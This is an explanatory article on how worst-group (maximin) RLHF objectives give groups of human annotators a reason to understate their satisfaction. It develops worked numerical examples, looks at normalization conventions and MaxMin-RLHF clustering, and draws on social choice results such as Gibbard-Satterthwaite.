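# Incentives to exaggerate dissatisfaction when AI training maximizes the least-satisfied group

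## How training for the least-satisfied group works

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments. People compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Since people disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgments into one model. Under a *worst-group objective*, the developer sorts the people who give feedback into groups and trains the model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Researchers also call this rule maximin, max-min or egalitarian. It prevents a majority from simply outvoting a small group, but it also gives a group a reason to report less satisfaction than it feels, because appearing dissatisfied can increase its influence on the model.

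Suppose farmers live upstream in a river valley, fishers live downstream, and both use the same chatbot. People often ask it why the river runs low in summer. It can give a balanced answer, which covers both drought and irrigation, or one that plays irrigation down. The farmers prefer the second answer but find the balanced one acceptable, while the fishers prefer the balanced one. Now suppose the farmers pretend that the balanced answer is worthless to them.

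| | Balanced answer | Farmers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Farmers, reported satisfaction | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fishers, true and reported | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lowest score if everyone is truthful | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lowest score after the farmers pretend | 0 | 0.375 |

With truthful reports, the balanced answer has the higher minimum, so the developer picks it. After the pretence, the farmers' answer has the higher minimum, and the switch moves the farmers from 0.5 to 0.75 and the fishers down to 0.375. The valley is fictional, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses exactly these numbers to prove that a worst-group method can reward misreporting. The proof assumes the chatbot always gives the same answer. If it can alternate, the same lie leads it to give the farmers' answer four times in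 seven, and the farmers still gain, reaching about 0.64.

### From labels to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that can already write and follow instructions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current alignment work, used by all the leading labs.

The developer first collects *pairwise labels*. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an *annotator*, a person whose feedback goes into training, marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can define it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) put it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. However, a single label records only which answer was better, not by how much.

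Next the developer fits a *reward model*, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how much the annotators value that answer. To get from labels to numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

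Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. The chance that an annotator picks the first answer depends on how far its reward exceeds the second's. If the rewards are equal, the annotator picks each answer 50% of the time. If they differ by 1, the annotator picks the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the labels in the dataset most probable.

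In this model, strength of feeling affects only how consistently people choose. Someone who cares a great deal picks the same answer almost every time, while someone who barely cares wavers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that if everyone chose with perfect consistency, the labels would contain no information about intensity. The farmers' true gap of 0.25 means they choose their own answer over the balanced one in 56% of comparisons. To fake a gap of 0.75, they have to choose it in 68%, a modest change in each farmer's labels.

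The formula also depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons alone do not fix the overall level of a group's scores. Identifying the lowest-scoring group requires that level, so the developer has to supply it through a convention about what counts as zero or an assumption about the form of the reward function.

Finally the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

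$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model being trained, usually called the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stands for the model at the start of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to the kind that people compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

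The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.25 higher. The chatbot then gives the higher-reward answer 56% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 92% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large at this stage, and the same arithmetic applies to errors someone introduced deliberately.

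### The average and the worst-group objective

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels and fits one reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that, with plentiful data, the fitted preferences become an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

The alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each *group*, meaning a set of annotators whose feedback the developer models together. The developer may define the groups in advance or find them by clustering. A group's *satisfaction*, $F_u(\pi)$ for group $u$, is then the average reward that its own reward model assigns to the chatbot's behavior. Its true satisfaction is the same quantity computed from the group's real preferences, which the developer never sees. With $m$ groups, the *average objective* is

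$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{u=1}^{m} F_u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the worst-group objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u} F_u(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The formulas differ only in the operation applied to the groups' scores, yet they can lead to opposite choices. In the valley, when everyone is truthful, the farmers' answer has the higher average (0.5625 against 0.5), but the balanced answer has the higher minimum (0.5 against 0.375). Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but the first has the higher minimum, so maximizing the minimum selects it.

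The group with the lowest reported satisfaction is the *binding group*. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes the objective as steering the model to cater to that group. The training algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* does this by finding the lowest-scoring group at each step and updating the model on that group's reward. The other groups' scores affect that step only by determining which group is lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from what they call the egalitarian rule, under which society should maximize the minimum utility of its members. They credit the rule to the economist Amartya Sen. The philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls identified the least advantaged by their share of goods such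 as income and wealth. Outsiders can check income against records, but the only record of a group's satisfaction with a chatbot is the group's own labels, so using reported satisfaction instead of Rawls's measure makes it possible for groups to exaggerate.

Training for the worst-off group also requires more comparisons from each annotator than pooled training does. If each person gives only one comparison and the two answers are chosen equally often, Halpern and colleagues explain, the developer cannot tell whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split into two camps with strong opposite views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. The developer therefore has to track who gave which labels, and each group's labels then shape a separate score for that group.

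Training for the least-satisfied group is, for now, more a research topic than a routine practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among the methods that make the rule for combining people's preferences explicit, and cautions that some of the links between such methods and social choice are not yet settled practice.

### Truthful reports and strategyproof rules

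An annotator reports truthfully when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that annotator's real rewards. Truthful labels can still contradict one another because the formula is probabilistic. A *misreport* is a set of labels that follows the formula with a different reward function, which the annotator has chosen for its effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately define misreporting by the reward function, so that flipping an individual label to undo a random slip does not count as strategy. *Understating satisfaction* is a misreport that makes a group look less satisfied with some behavior than it is. The group need not do this for every behavior. The farmers, for example, understate their satisfaction with the balanced answer but report their satisfaction with the other answer accurately. Much of the literature calls any strategic misreport "manipulation", and *Barriers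 to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, uses the word as a purely technical term.

A training rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $J_i$ for participant $i$'s true satisfaction with the model that comes out of training, $D_i$ for truthful data from $i$, $\tilde{D}_i$ for data from a misreport, and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's data. The rule is strategyproof if

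$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(D_i, D_{-i})\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})\big]$$

for every participant, every misreport and every possible $D_{-i}$. It is *approximately strategyproof* if misreporting can beat the truth by at most a stated small amount $\varepsilon$. The weaker notion is the practical one for RLHF. Developers estimate rewards from a limited number of noisy labels, and Kleine Buening and colleagues find that estimation error can open a small gain from lying even under a rule that would be exactly strategyproof with perfect information.

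An objective fails the definition if a group can gain by lying in even one situation, so the valley example already rules out the worst-group objective. The average objective fails too. If the farmers are truthful and the fishers claim that the farmers' answer is worth 0 to them, that answer's average falls from 0.5625 to 0.375 and the fishers get the balanced answer they wanted.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem gives a classical reason to expect such failures. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved it independently. It covers voting rules that use each voter's ranking of the options to pick a single winner, without any use of chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

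The theorem needs each of its conditions. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. If the rule can use chance, a developer could draw one voter at random and adopt that person's favorite, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that either respond to only one voter or confine the outcome to a fixed pair. More rules can be strategyproof if preferences have a restricted form. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that people's utilities are linear in a fixed list of features, and prove that deciding each query by its own vote is then strategyproof. The theorem does apply to RLHF when preferences are unrestricted, since Kleine Buening and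 colleagues show how to rewrite any election as a training problem with one answer per candidate. It establishes that somebody gains by lying in some situation, but not how often that happens or how much they can gain.

### Sincere and feigned dissatisfaction

Some groups score low because the model serves them badly, so a low score does not mean that anyone is pretending. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions built into reward models with those of different parts of the public and found a poor match for several demographic groups. If the valley's chatbot has been giving the farmers' answer, the fishers' low score is accurate, and another answer would raise it. A worst-group objective is meant to help groups in this position.

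Other groups are hard to please and honest about it. Suppose the valley also has a community of river engineers who find both answers superficial and truthfully score the balanced one 0.1 and the farmers' one 0.15. They are now the least-satisfied group whichever answer the chatbot gives. The developer switches to the farmers' answer to give the engineers 0.05 more, and the fishers lose 0.125. One can fairly object to the objective that produces this outcome, or to comparing the engineers' scale with everyone else's. But a rule that rewarded honesty would not change the outcome, because the engineers were already honest.

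The farmers are different because they are more satisfied than they report. Theirs is the only one of these cases that involves an incentive to exaggerate, but feigned dissatisfaction can look exactly like sincere dissatisfaction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels depend only on the reward function that the annotator answers from, so the farmers' false labels have the same distribution as the truthful labels of a community that finds the balanced answer worthless. That community has a legitimate claim on the model's behavior. A developer who discounted all low scores to counter the farmers' exaggeration would also deny the legitimate claims of that community and the fishers.

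Pretending to be dissatisfied also differs from sabotage. A separate line of research covers adversaries who corrupt some fraction of the labels to damage the model, whereas the farmers want a chatbot that suits them and lie only because lying helps them get it. They also have to know that lying helps. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their feedback, and an annotator who has never heard of the worst-group objective has no particular reason to pretend.

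## How understating satisfaction gains influence

Annotators who understand the worst-group objective can work out which lies would help them. Suppose that each group gives the developer a satisfaction score for every option, and that the developer trusts those scores. In practice, annotators would have to express the same lies through pairwise labels.

A group that understates its satisfaction is more likely to have the lowest reported score, which is the score the developer tries to raise. If the group still ranks the options in their true order, the options that raise its reported score are the ones it really prefers.

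### The lie in the valley

In the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, each answer has two features and each group has two weights. A group's satisfaction with an answer is the weighted sum of the answer's features, using the group's weights. In the valley, the first feature could be how fully an answer covers drought and the second how fully it covers irrigation. The balanced answer has features (1/2, 1/2) and the farmers' answer has (3/4, 0). The farmers care only about drought, so their weights are (1, 0), and the fishers care about both topics equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2).

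The farmers report the weights (1, −1), as though they disliked coverage of irrigation as much as they like coverage of drought. Their reported scores become

$$\text{balanced answer: } 1\cdot\tfrac12 - 1\cdot\tfrac12 = 0, \qquad \text{farmers' answer: } 1\cdot\tfrac34 - 1\cdot 0 = \tfrac34$$

The balanced answer's rating drops from 1/2 to 0, while the farmers' answer stays at 3/4 because it does not cover irrigation. The developer switches to the farmers' answer because its lowest rating, the fishers' 3/8, is now higher than the balanced answer's 0.

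A much smaller lie would have been enough. If the farmers report a weight of −*s* on irrigation, they score the balanced answer at (1 − *s*)/2, which is below 3/8 when *s* exceeds 1/4. The proof leaves out the KL penalty, which would dampen the switch, and assumes the developer has enough labels to recover the reported weights exactly.

If the chatbot can alternate between answers, the developer stops once it gives the farmers' favorite four times in seven, because the farmers' reported score has then caught up with the fishers' score. The farmers can do better by also understating their satisfaction with their favorite. Suppose they subtract 0.375 from both true scores, reporting 0.125 for the balanced answer and 0.375 for their favorite. Their reported score then never exceeds the fishers' score, whatever the mixture. The developer keeps raising the farmers' reported score until the chatbot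 always gives their favorite, and their true score is 0.75 instead of 0.64.

The same conflict arises far from chatbot training. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) proves that when a group combines its members' answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, no strategyproof rule can satisfy a maximin requirement. *Rawlsian equity* (2026) proves a similar result for a fairness rule that assigns one object to each person. Under that rule, a false ranking changes the priorities that decide who gets which object.

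### A sliding choice between two groups

A case with more than two possible answers shows more clearly how influence grows with the size of the lie. Suppose the developer can set the chatbot anywhere on a scale *x* from 0 to 1, where group A's satisfaction is *x* and group B's is 1 − *x*. If both groups report truthfully, the developer maximizes the smaller of the two by choosing *x* = 1/2.

Now A subtracts *c* from its score at every setting, so the developer solves

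$$\max_{x}\; \min\,(x - c,\; 1 - x)$$

A's reported score is the lower one at small values of *x* and B's is the lower one at large values. The best setting is where they meet:

$$x - c = 1 - x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

| Amount A subtracts | Chosen setting | A's reported score | A's true satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
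| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each unit that A subtracts raises its true satisfaction by half a unit and lowers B's by the same amount. At *c* = 1, A has full control. The developer sees nothing wrong, because A's reported score equals B's in every row.

The same subtraction gains a group nothing when training maximizes the average. With *m* groups, it lowers every option's average by *c*/*m*, so the ranking doesn't change. If the valley's farmers subtract 0.375 from both of their scores, the averages fall from 0.5 and 0.5625 to 0.3125 and 0.375, and the farmers' answer still leads by 0.0625. Maximizing the average does reward other lies, such as exaggerating the gap between two options.

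### When both groups exaggerate

B can respond in kind. If A subtracts $c_A$ and B subtracts $c_B$, the reported scores meet at

$$x = \frac{1 + c_A - c_B}{2}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two lies matters. If A subtracts 1, B can restore the midpoint by subtracting 1 as well, or take full control by subtracting 2. A would then have to subtract 3 to get full control back. Without a limit on reports, this race never settles, because at least one group always lacks full control and can gain by subtracting more.

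Suppose the developer therefore rejects any score below −1. Each group then does best to report scores as low as the limit allows, whatever the other does, so both subtract 1 and the setting returns to 1/2. Neither group has gained anything, but either would lose by stopping alone. If A went back to reporting truthfully while B still subtracted 1, the setting would fall to 0.

The developer also stops learning anything about the groups from their reports. Suppose B is worse off, with satisfaction 0.6 − *x*, because the chatbot writes B's language badly. With truthful reports, the developer would choose *x* = 0.3 and give both groups 0.3. Under the limit, both groups claim −1 for the setting they like least. A has to subtract 1 from its true satisfaction to reach −1, but B starts 0.4 lower and can subtract only 0.6. The developer then chooses *x* = 0.5, which gives A 0.5 and B 0.1. The limit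 stops the race to exaggerate, but B loses the protection that the worst-group objective was meant to provide, because being worse off left it less room to exaggerate.

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining, where each side may misstate how much it values a deal. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) considers two people who divide goods by a rule that maximizes the product of their gains. In one example, the first person would get a third of the goods if both were truthful. If the rules allow only reports that show some aversion to risk or none, the second person's true report is already at the limit. Only the first person can exaggerate, and their share rises to half. Without the restriction, the first person's share could settle anywhere between a quarter and a half, and some pairs of claims were so greedy that a coin toss had to decide who got everything.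 This rule maximizes a product rather than a minimum, but limiting reports has a similar effect in both cases. It makes the outcome predictable and favors whoever had more room to lie.

Outcomes can still reflect people's true preferences when everyone lies. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyzes two people who divide several goods and both misreport their preferences. The stable outcomes include the divisions they would reach by trading from equal budgets according to their true preferences. In the sliding case, everyone knows which direction each group prefers, so the groups can lie only about levels. With several goods, people also differ in what they want, and their false reports can still reflect those differences. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends such results to larger groups and to public goods, which everyone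 shares. For public goods, however, the result can fail even with two people, unless everyone prefers having some of each good to going without one of them. A chatbot that all groups use is closer to a public good than to a set of goods to divide, so its developer has limited reason to rely on Sobel's result.

### Putting every group on the same scale

The worst-group objective also depends on the units in which a group reports its satisfaction. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's satisfaction is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, so maximizing the minimum gives a tariff of 1/2. If the Union's numbers double to 2(1 − *t*), the tariff rises to 2/3, which is worse for the Union. By the same arithmetic, the Union could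 lower the tariff to 1/3 by halving its numbers. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which a participant with scaled-down utilities gets "predominant importance" under a rule that puts the worst-off first.

A developer can block both subtraction and shrinking by putting every group on the same scale. Each group's least-liked option counts as 0, its favorite counts as 1, and the other options fall in between in proportion. If A subtracts *c* from every score or divides every score by ten, its rescaled scores stay the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in bargaining theory is closely related, but it sets the zero at what each side would get if the talks failed.

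But a group can still lie about the values in between, which are the ones it gives to compromise options. In another version of the tariff example, the Union's satisfaction is again 1 − *t*, but the country's is √*t*. Both scales already run from 0 to 1. Kıbrıs calculates that maximizing the minimum gives a tariff of 0.38, where both sides have a satisfaction of 0.62. If the country reports *t* instead of √*t*, its report is still correct at 0 and 1 but too low everywhere between. For a tariff of 0.25, for instance, it reports a satisfaction of 0.25 when the true value is 0.5. The tariff then rises to 0.5, which raises the country's true satisfaction from 0.62 to 0.71 and lowers the Union's to 0.5.

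If the Union's satisfaction were really √(1 − *t*), it could understate its satisfaction in the same way. The tariff would be 0.5 whether both sides told the truth or both lied, so rescaling does not stop them from competing to understate their satisfaction either.

Rescaling limits the damage from lying, provided the chatbot can alternate between options. With two groups, the developer could give each group's favorite half the time, which scores at least 0.5 for both on their rescaled reports. The policy that maximizes the lower score must also give both groups at least 0.5, so a truthful group gets at least half of its scale, however the other group lies. With *m* groups, a truthful group gets at least 1/*m* of its scale by the same argument. Raw scores offer no such guarantee. In the sliding case, A left B with 0 by subtracting 1 from its own scores.

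Rescaling provides this protection, but it also erases honest differences in level. It would treat the worse-off B, with satisfaction 0.6 − *x*, exactly like a B with satisfaction 1 − *x*, and lead to the midpoint in both cases. The valley's river engineers prefer one superficial answer to another by 0.05, and rescaling would make that difference count as much as any other group's strongest preference. A developer who adopts a worst-group objective to help groups that are worse off overall would lose the evidence of which groups those are.

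If people see every option as either good or bad, they have no values in between to misstate. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, point to several such settings where putting the worst-off first is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting their preferences. The rule they study breaks ties in favor of the next worst-off, and so on upward. They knew of no truthful method that carries out this rule when dividing a cake whose value varies gradually from place to place. These settings all involve dividing goods, so the positive results do not necessarily extend to a chatbot that every group shares.

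### How a lie can backfire

We now return to raw scores, in an example where the chatbot has three possible styles. Style *a* is a compromise, *b* is A's favorite and *c* is B's favorite.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's true satisfaction | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B's satisfaction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Lowest score if A is truthful | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score if A reports 0 for *a* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
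| Lowest score if A reports 0 for *a* and *c* | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With truthful reports, the developer chooses the compromise and A gets 0.6. A prefers *b*, so it reports 0 for the compromise. But *c*, B's favorite, has the next-highest minimum, so the developer chooses *c* and A gets 0.2, which is 0.4 less than it got by reporting truthfully. If A also reports 0 for *c*, the developer chooses *b* and A gets 1, which is 0.4 more than it got by reporting truthfully.

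The first lie backfired because it placed *a* below *c*, reversing A's true order. When the developer must choose a single option, a lie that lowers A's scores but keeps its options in their true order cannot hurt A, apart from ties. Suppose such a lie made the developer switch to an option that A likes less. A scores the new option below the old one, so the switch can raise the minimum only if another group gave the old option its lowest score. A's lie does not change that group's scores, and A's honest score for the new option was at least as high as its false one, so the developer would already have preferred the new option.

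In this example, reporting false zeros changes A's satisfaction less if the chatbot can alternate between styles. Reporting 0 for *a* then lowers A's satisfaction by about 0.02, and reporting 0 for both *a* and *c* raises it by about 0.02, because in each case the developer mixes *b* and *c* in nearly equal parts. A can still get its favorite every time by dividing all of its true scores by ten. A's reported scores are then at most 0.1 and B's are at least 0.1, so the developer in effect maximizes A's satisfaction alone.

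### What a liar has to know

To get *b* by lowering selected scores, A has to know roughly what B's score for *b* is, because A must lower its own scores for both other styles below it. B's score is 0.1, so if A lowers *c* only to 0.15, the developer still chooses *c*. Shrinking every score requires much less knowledge, since A only has to shrink them enough.

Carrero, Rodríguez and Rubio (2020), in *Measuring the benefits of lying in MARA under egalitarian social welfare*, studied an organizer who divides goods to maximize the satisfaction of the least-satisfied person and places no restriction on reports. They proved that the best lie is to multiply all of one's true values by a factor so small that one would appear worse off than everyone else even after receiving nearly everything. In their main example, four people shared ten items, each valued between 0 and 100. When the first person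 told the truth, they received three items worth a total of 221. With the best lie, they received seven items worth 435, and the other three people received one item each. Lying still beat telling the truth when the researchers made the liar's guesses about the other people's values so inaccurate that the errors were about as large as the whole range of values.

The results changed when everyone's values had to add up to 100, because lowering one value then meant raising another. Carrero and colleagues tried ten ready-made strategies, such as lowering the values of one's favorite items, and none helped. A computer search given everyone else's values found a lie tailored to the situation that raised the liar's true total from 34 to 49. This worked only if the liar could guess the others' values very accurately. When the errors in those guesses had a standard deviation of 4, with the average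 item worth 10, lying did worse than telling the truth.

Finding a tailored lie can also take a lot of computation. In *On the Hardness of Lying under Egalitarian Social Welfare*, Carrero, Rodríguez and Rubio (2021) considered a liar who cannot misstate the value of certain items, for example because everyone can see how much the liar needs them. They proved that deciding whether any lie reaches a given gain is then $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, one level above NP-complete problems in the standard ranking of computational difficulty. This result concerns the hardest cases as the number of items grows. A group trying to influence a choice among a handful of chatbot styles faces a much smaller search, and a group that can shrink all of its scores does not need to search.

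Requiring everyone's values to add up to the same total does not remove every lie that a person could spot without knowing what others report. A rule is *obviously manipulable* if some lie improves a participant's best case or worst case over all possible reports by others. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) proves that every method of dividing goods that maximizes the minimum value any person receives is obviously manipulable, even with a fixed total and only three people and four items. Such a lie may still fail against the reports that others actually make.

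A liar also has to know which objective the developer uses. Suppose the valley's farmers divide their scores by ten because they expect a worst-group objective, but the developer averages the groups' scores. With truthful reports, the farmers' answer would have won with an average of 0.5625, against 0.5 for the balanced answer. After the lie, the balanced answer wins by 0.275 to 0.225, and the farmers' true satisfaction is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

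## How exaggeration enters through comparisons, clusters and group weights

A group that reports scores can exaggerate its dissatisfaction by reporting lower ones. Annotators who compare pairs of answers never state a score, so they can look dissatisfied only by changing which answers they pick and how often. The effect depends on how the developer estimates satisfaction from these choices, sorts annotators into groups and weights each group.

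### The level that comparisons leave out

Comparisons fix only the differences between a group's rewards. A constant $c(x)$ added to all of them for a prompt $x$ cancels:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that developers therefore either normalize the learned rewards or use them only to compare and rank answers. With a single group this hardly matters, because the constant also drops out of the trained policy. But a worst-group objective has to compare reward levels between groups.

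In the valley example, a reward model that puts both of the farmers' scores 0.375 too low fits their truthful labels as well as the true scores do. With those scores, the developer picks the farmers' answer, although nobody lied. The farmers cannot lower both scores equally through their labels, because pairwise labels cannot express such a shift. The developer's convention for setting the overall level of the scores determines whether it happens.

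Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, explicitly add the same constant to every group's rewards. They note that the constant cancels from every comparison but can change which policy maximizes welfare. This happens because their main objective multiplies the groups' satisfactions. If the objective is instead the minimum satisfaction, a shared constant doesn't change which policy is best, but constants that differ between groups can.

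The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues fixes the level of each group's reward by making the reward a weighted sum of features with no constant term, so an answer that covers neither drought nor irrigation is worth 0 to everyone. If the chatbot sometimes refuses to answer, comparisons with the refusal reveal each group's level, and the farmers can lie through the labels they give. They pick the balanced answer over a refusal 50% of the time instead of their truthful 62%, but still pick their own answer over a refusal at their truthful rate of 68%.

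### Where the developer puts zero

Reward models built from large neural networks have no such natural zero, and their raw scores depend partly on how training happened to start. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) call normalization particularly crucial for max-min training in *MPO*. If one reward model scores every answer lower than the others do, that model largely determines how the trained chatbot behaves.

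The choice of normalization also determines which lies benefit the group that tells them. Suppose a chatbot nearly always gives a bland answer at first, and training can move it toward group A's favorite answer or group B's. Each group values its own favorite 2 points above both other answers, so truthful annotators pick it over either alternative 88% of the time. Now suppose A's annotators pretend to be nearly indifferent by picking their favorite only 62% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.5. The table shows how often the trained chatbot then gives A's favorite. The rest of the time, it gives B's.

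| Where the developer puts zero | A is truthful | A feigns indifference |
|---|---|---|
| At the starting model's average | 50% | 80% |
| At each group's own best answer | 50% | 20% |
| At the least-liked answer, with the favorite at 1 | 50% | 50% |

These figures come from an original calculation that leaves out the KL penalty. None of the papers discussed here has tested them on a trained model.

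In the first row, satisfaction means gain over the starting model. If the chatbot gives A's favorite with probability $p$, A appears to gain $0.5p$ and B gains $2(1-p)$. These gains are equal at $p=0.8$. A looks poorly served because no answer seems to please it much, so the developer makes A's favorite more likely. A's true gain rises from 1 to 1.6 and B's falls from 1 to 0.4. Subtracting each group's lowest reward, another convention that Wang and colleagues list, gives the same result here.

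The second row approximates the normalization that Wang and colleagues adopt:

$$\mathcal{P}(r)=r(x,y)-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\big]$$

The subtracted term is the most a chatbot trained for this group alone could achieve after the KL penalty. The normalized score therefore measures how far the group falls short of its own ideal. When $\beta$ is small, that ideal is close to the group always getting its favorite answer. A group that seems indifferent then appears to lose little when the developer ignores it, so A's lie backfires. A would do better to exaggerate its enthusiasm. If its annotators picked their favorite 98% of the time, implying a gap of 4, the chatbot would give that answer 67% of the time.

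The third row uses the 0-to-1 scale. Feigning indifference by shrinking every gap in the same proportion achieves nothing on this scale, because rescaling stretches the gaps back to full size. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply this scale to what each person gets from every possible policy. They start from people's behavior, which looks the same if someone's rewards double or shift by a constant, so they strongly prefer methods that ignore such changes. They leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since that person has no gap to stretch.

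Annotators can still use pairwise labels to tell the lie that this scale does not prevent, which is understating their satisfaction with a compromise. Suppose a group's favorite is worth 2 more than its least-liked answer and the compromise is worth 1.5 more, so the compromise sits at 0.75 on the scale. Truthful annotators pick the compromise over the least-liked answer 82% of the time and the favorite over the compromise 62% of the time. If they swap those two rates, the compromise falls to 0.25. The favorite still beats the least-liked answer in 88% of comparisons, so the ends of the scale don't move.

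Wang and colleagues used another option, Z-normalization, when they trained a MaxMin-RLHF model for comparison with their own method. Z-normalization subtracts a reward model's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It also removes shifts and changes of scale, but a group can still alter the relative positions of its answers.

A rate of 62% can also have several honest explanations. Every annotator might waver, choosing the first answer 62% of the time. The group might be firmly split, with 62% always choosing one answer and 38% always choosing the other. Or about a quarter might prefer the first answer while everyone else has no preference and picks at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between these explanations.

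Asking the same person twice separates annotators who waver, who would contradict themselves 47% of the time, from those who firmly disagree with one another, who never would. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed both results on synthetic data. But neither method shows whether indifference is sincere, since annotators who want to look indifferent can contradict themselves on purpose or abstain.

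### How MaxMin-RLHF forms groups and chooses between them

If nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to, the developer has to infer it from the same labels. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with a reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, the algorithm calculates how probable each reward model makes that person's labels. It places the annotator entirely in the cluster with the best fit.
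3. It refits each reward model to the labels of the annotators in its cluster, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the process converges.
4. It scores the current chatbot with every reward model and selects the cluster with the lowest average reward.
5. It updates the chatbot to raise that cluster's reward, subject to the KL penalty, and returns to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when some information, here group membership, is hidden. Step 5 uses proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Step 4 compares the reward models' outputs directly, so the missing level is a problem there too.

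Chakraborty and colleagues tested the clustering on 60 simulated annotators, divided equally between two groups. GPT-4 produced the annotators' labels by following written descriptions of their preferences. The researchers set the number of clusters to two, and every annotator was in the right cluster after the fourth iteration. The simulated annotators had no reason to mislabel anything. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that binary comparisons may not be enough to tell hidden groups apart without additional structure, and describes proposals to collect three-way or otherwise richer feedback.

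### Forming or capturing a cluster

An annotator's labels determine the annotator's cluster and what that cluster's reward model learns, so people who coordinate their labels can influence both. The two examples below are original calculations based on the published algorithm. The experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues do not cover them.

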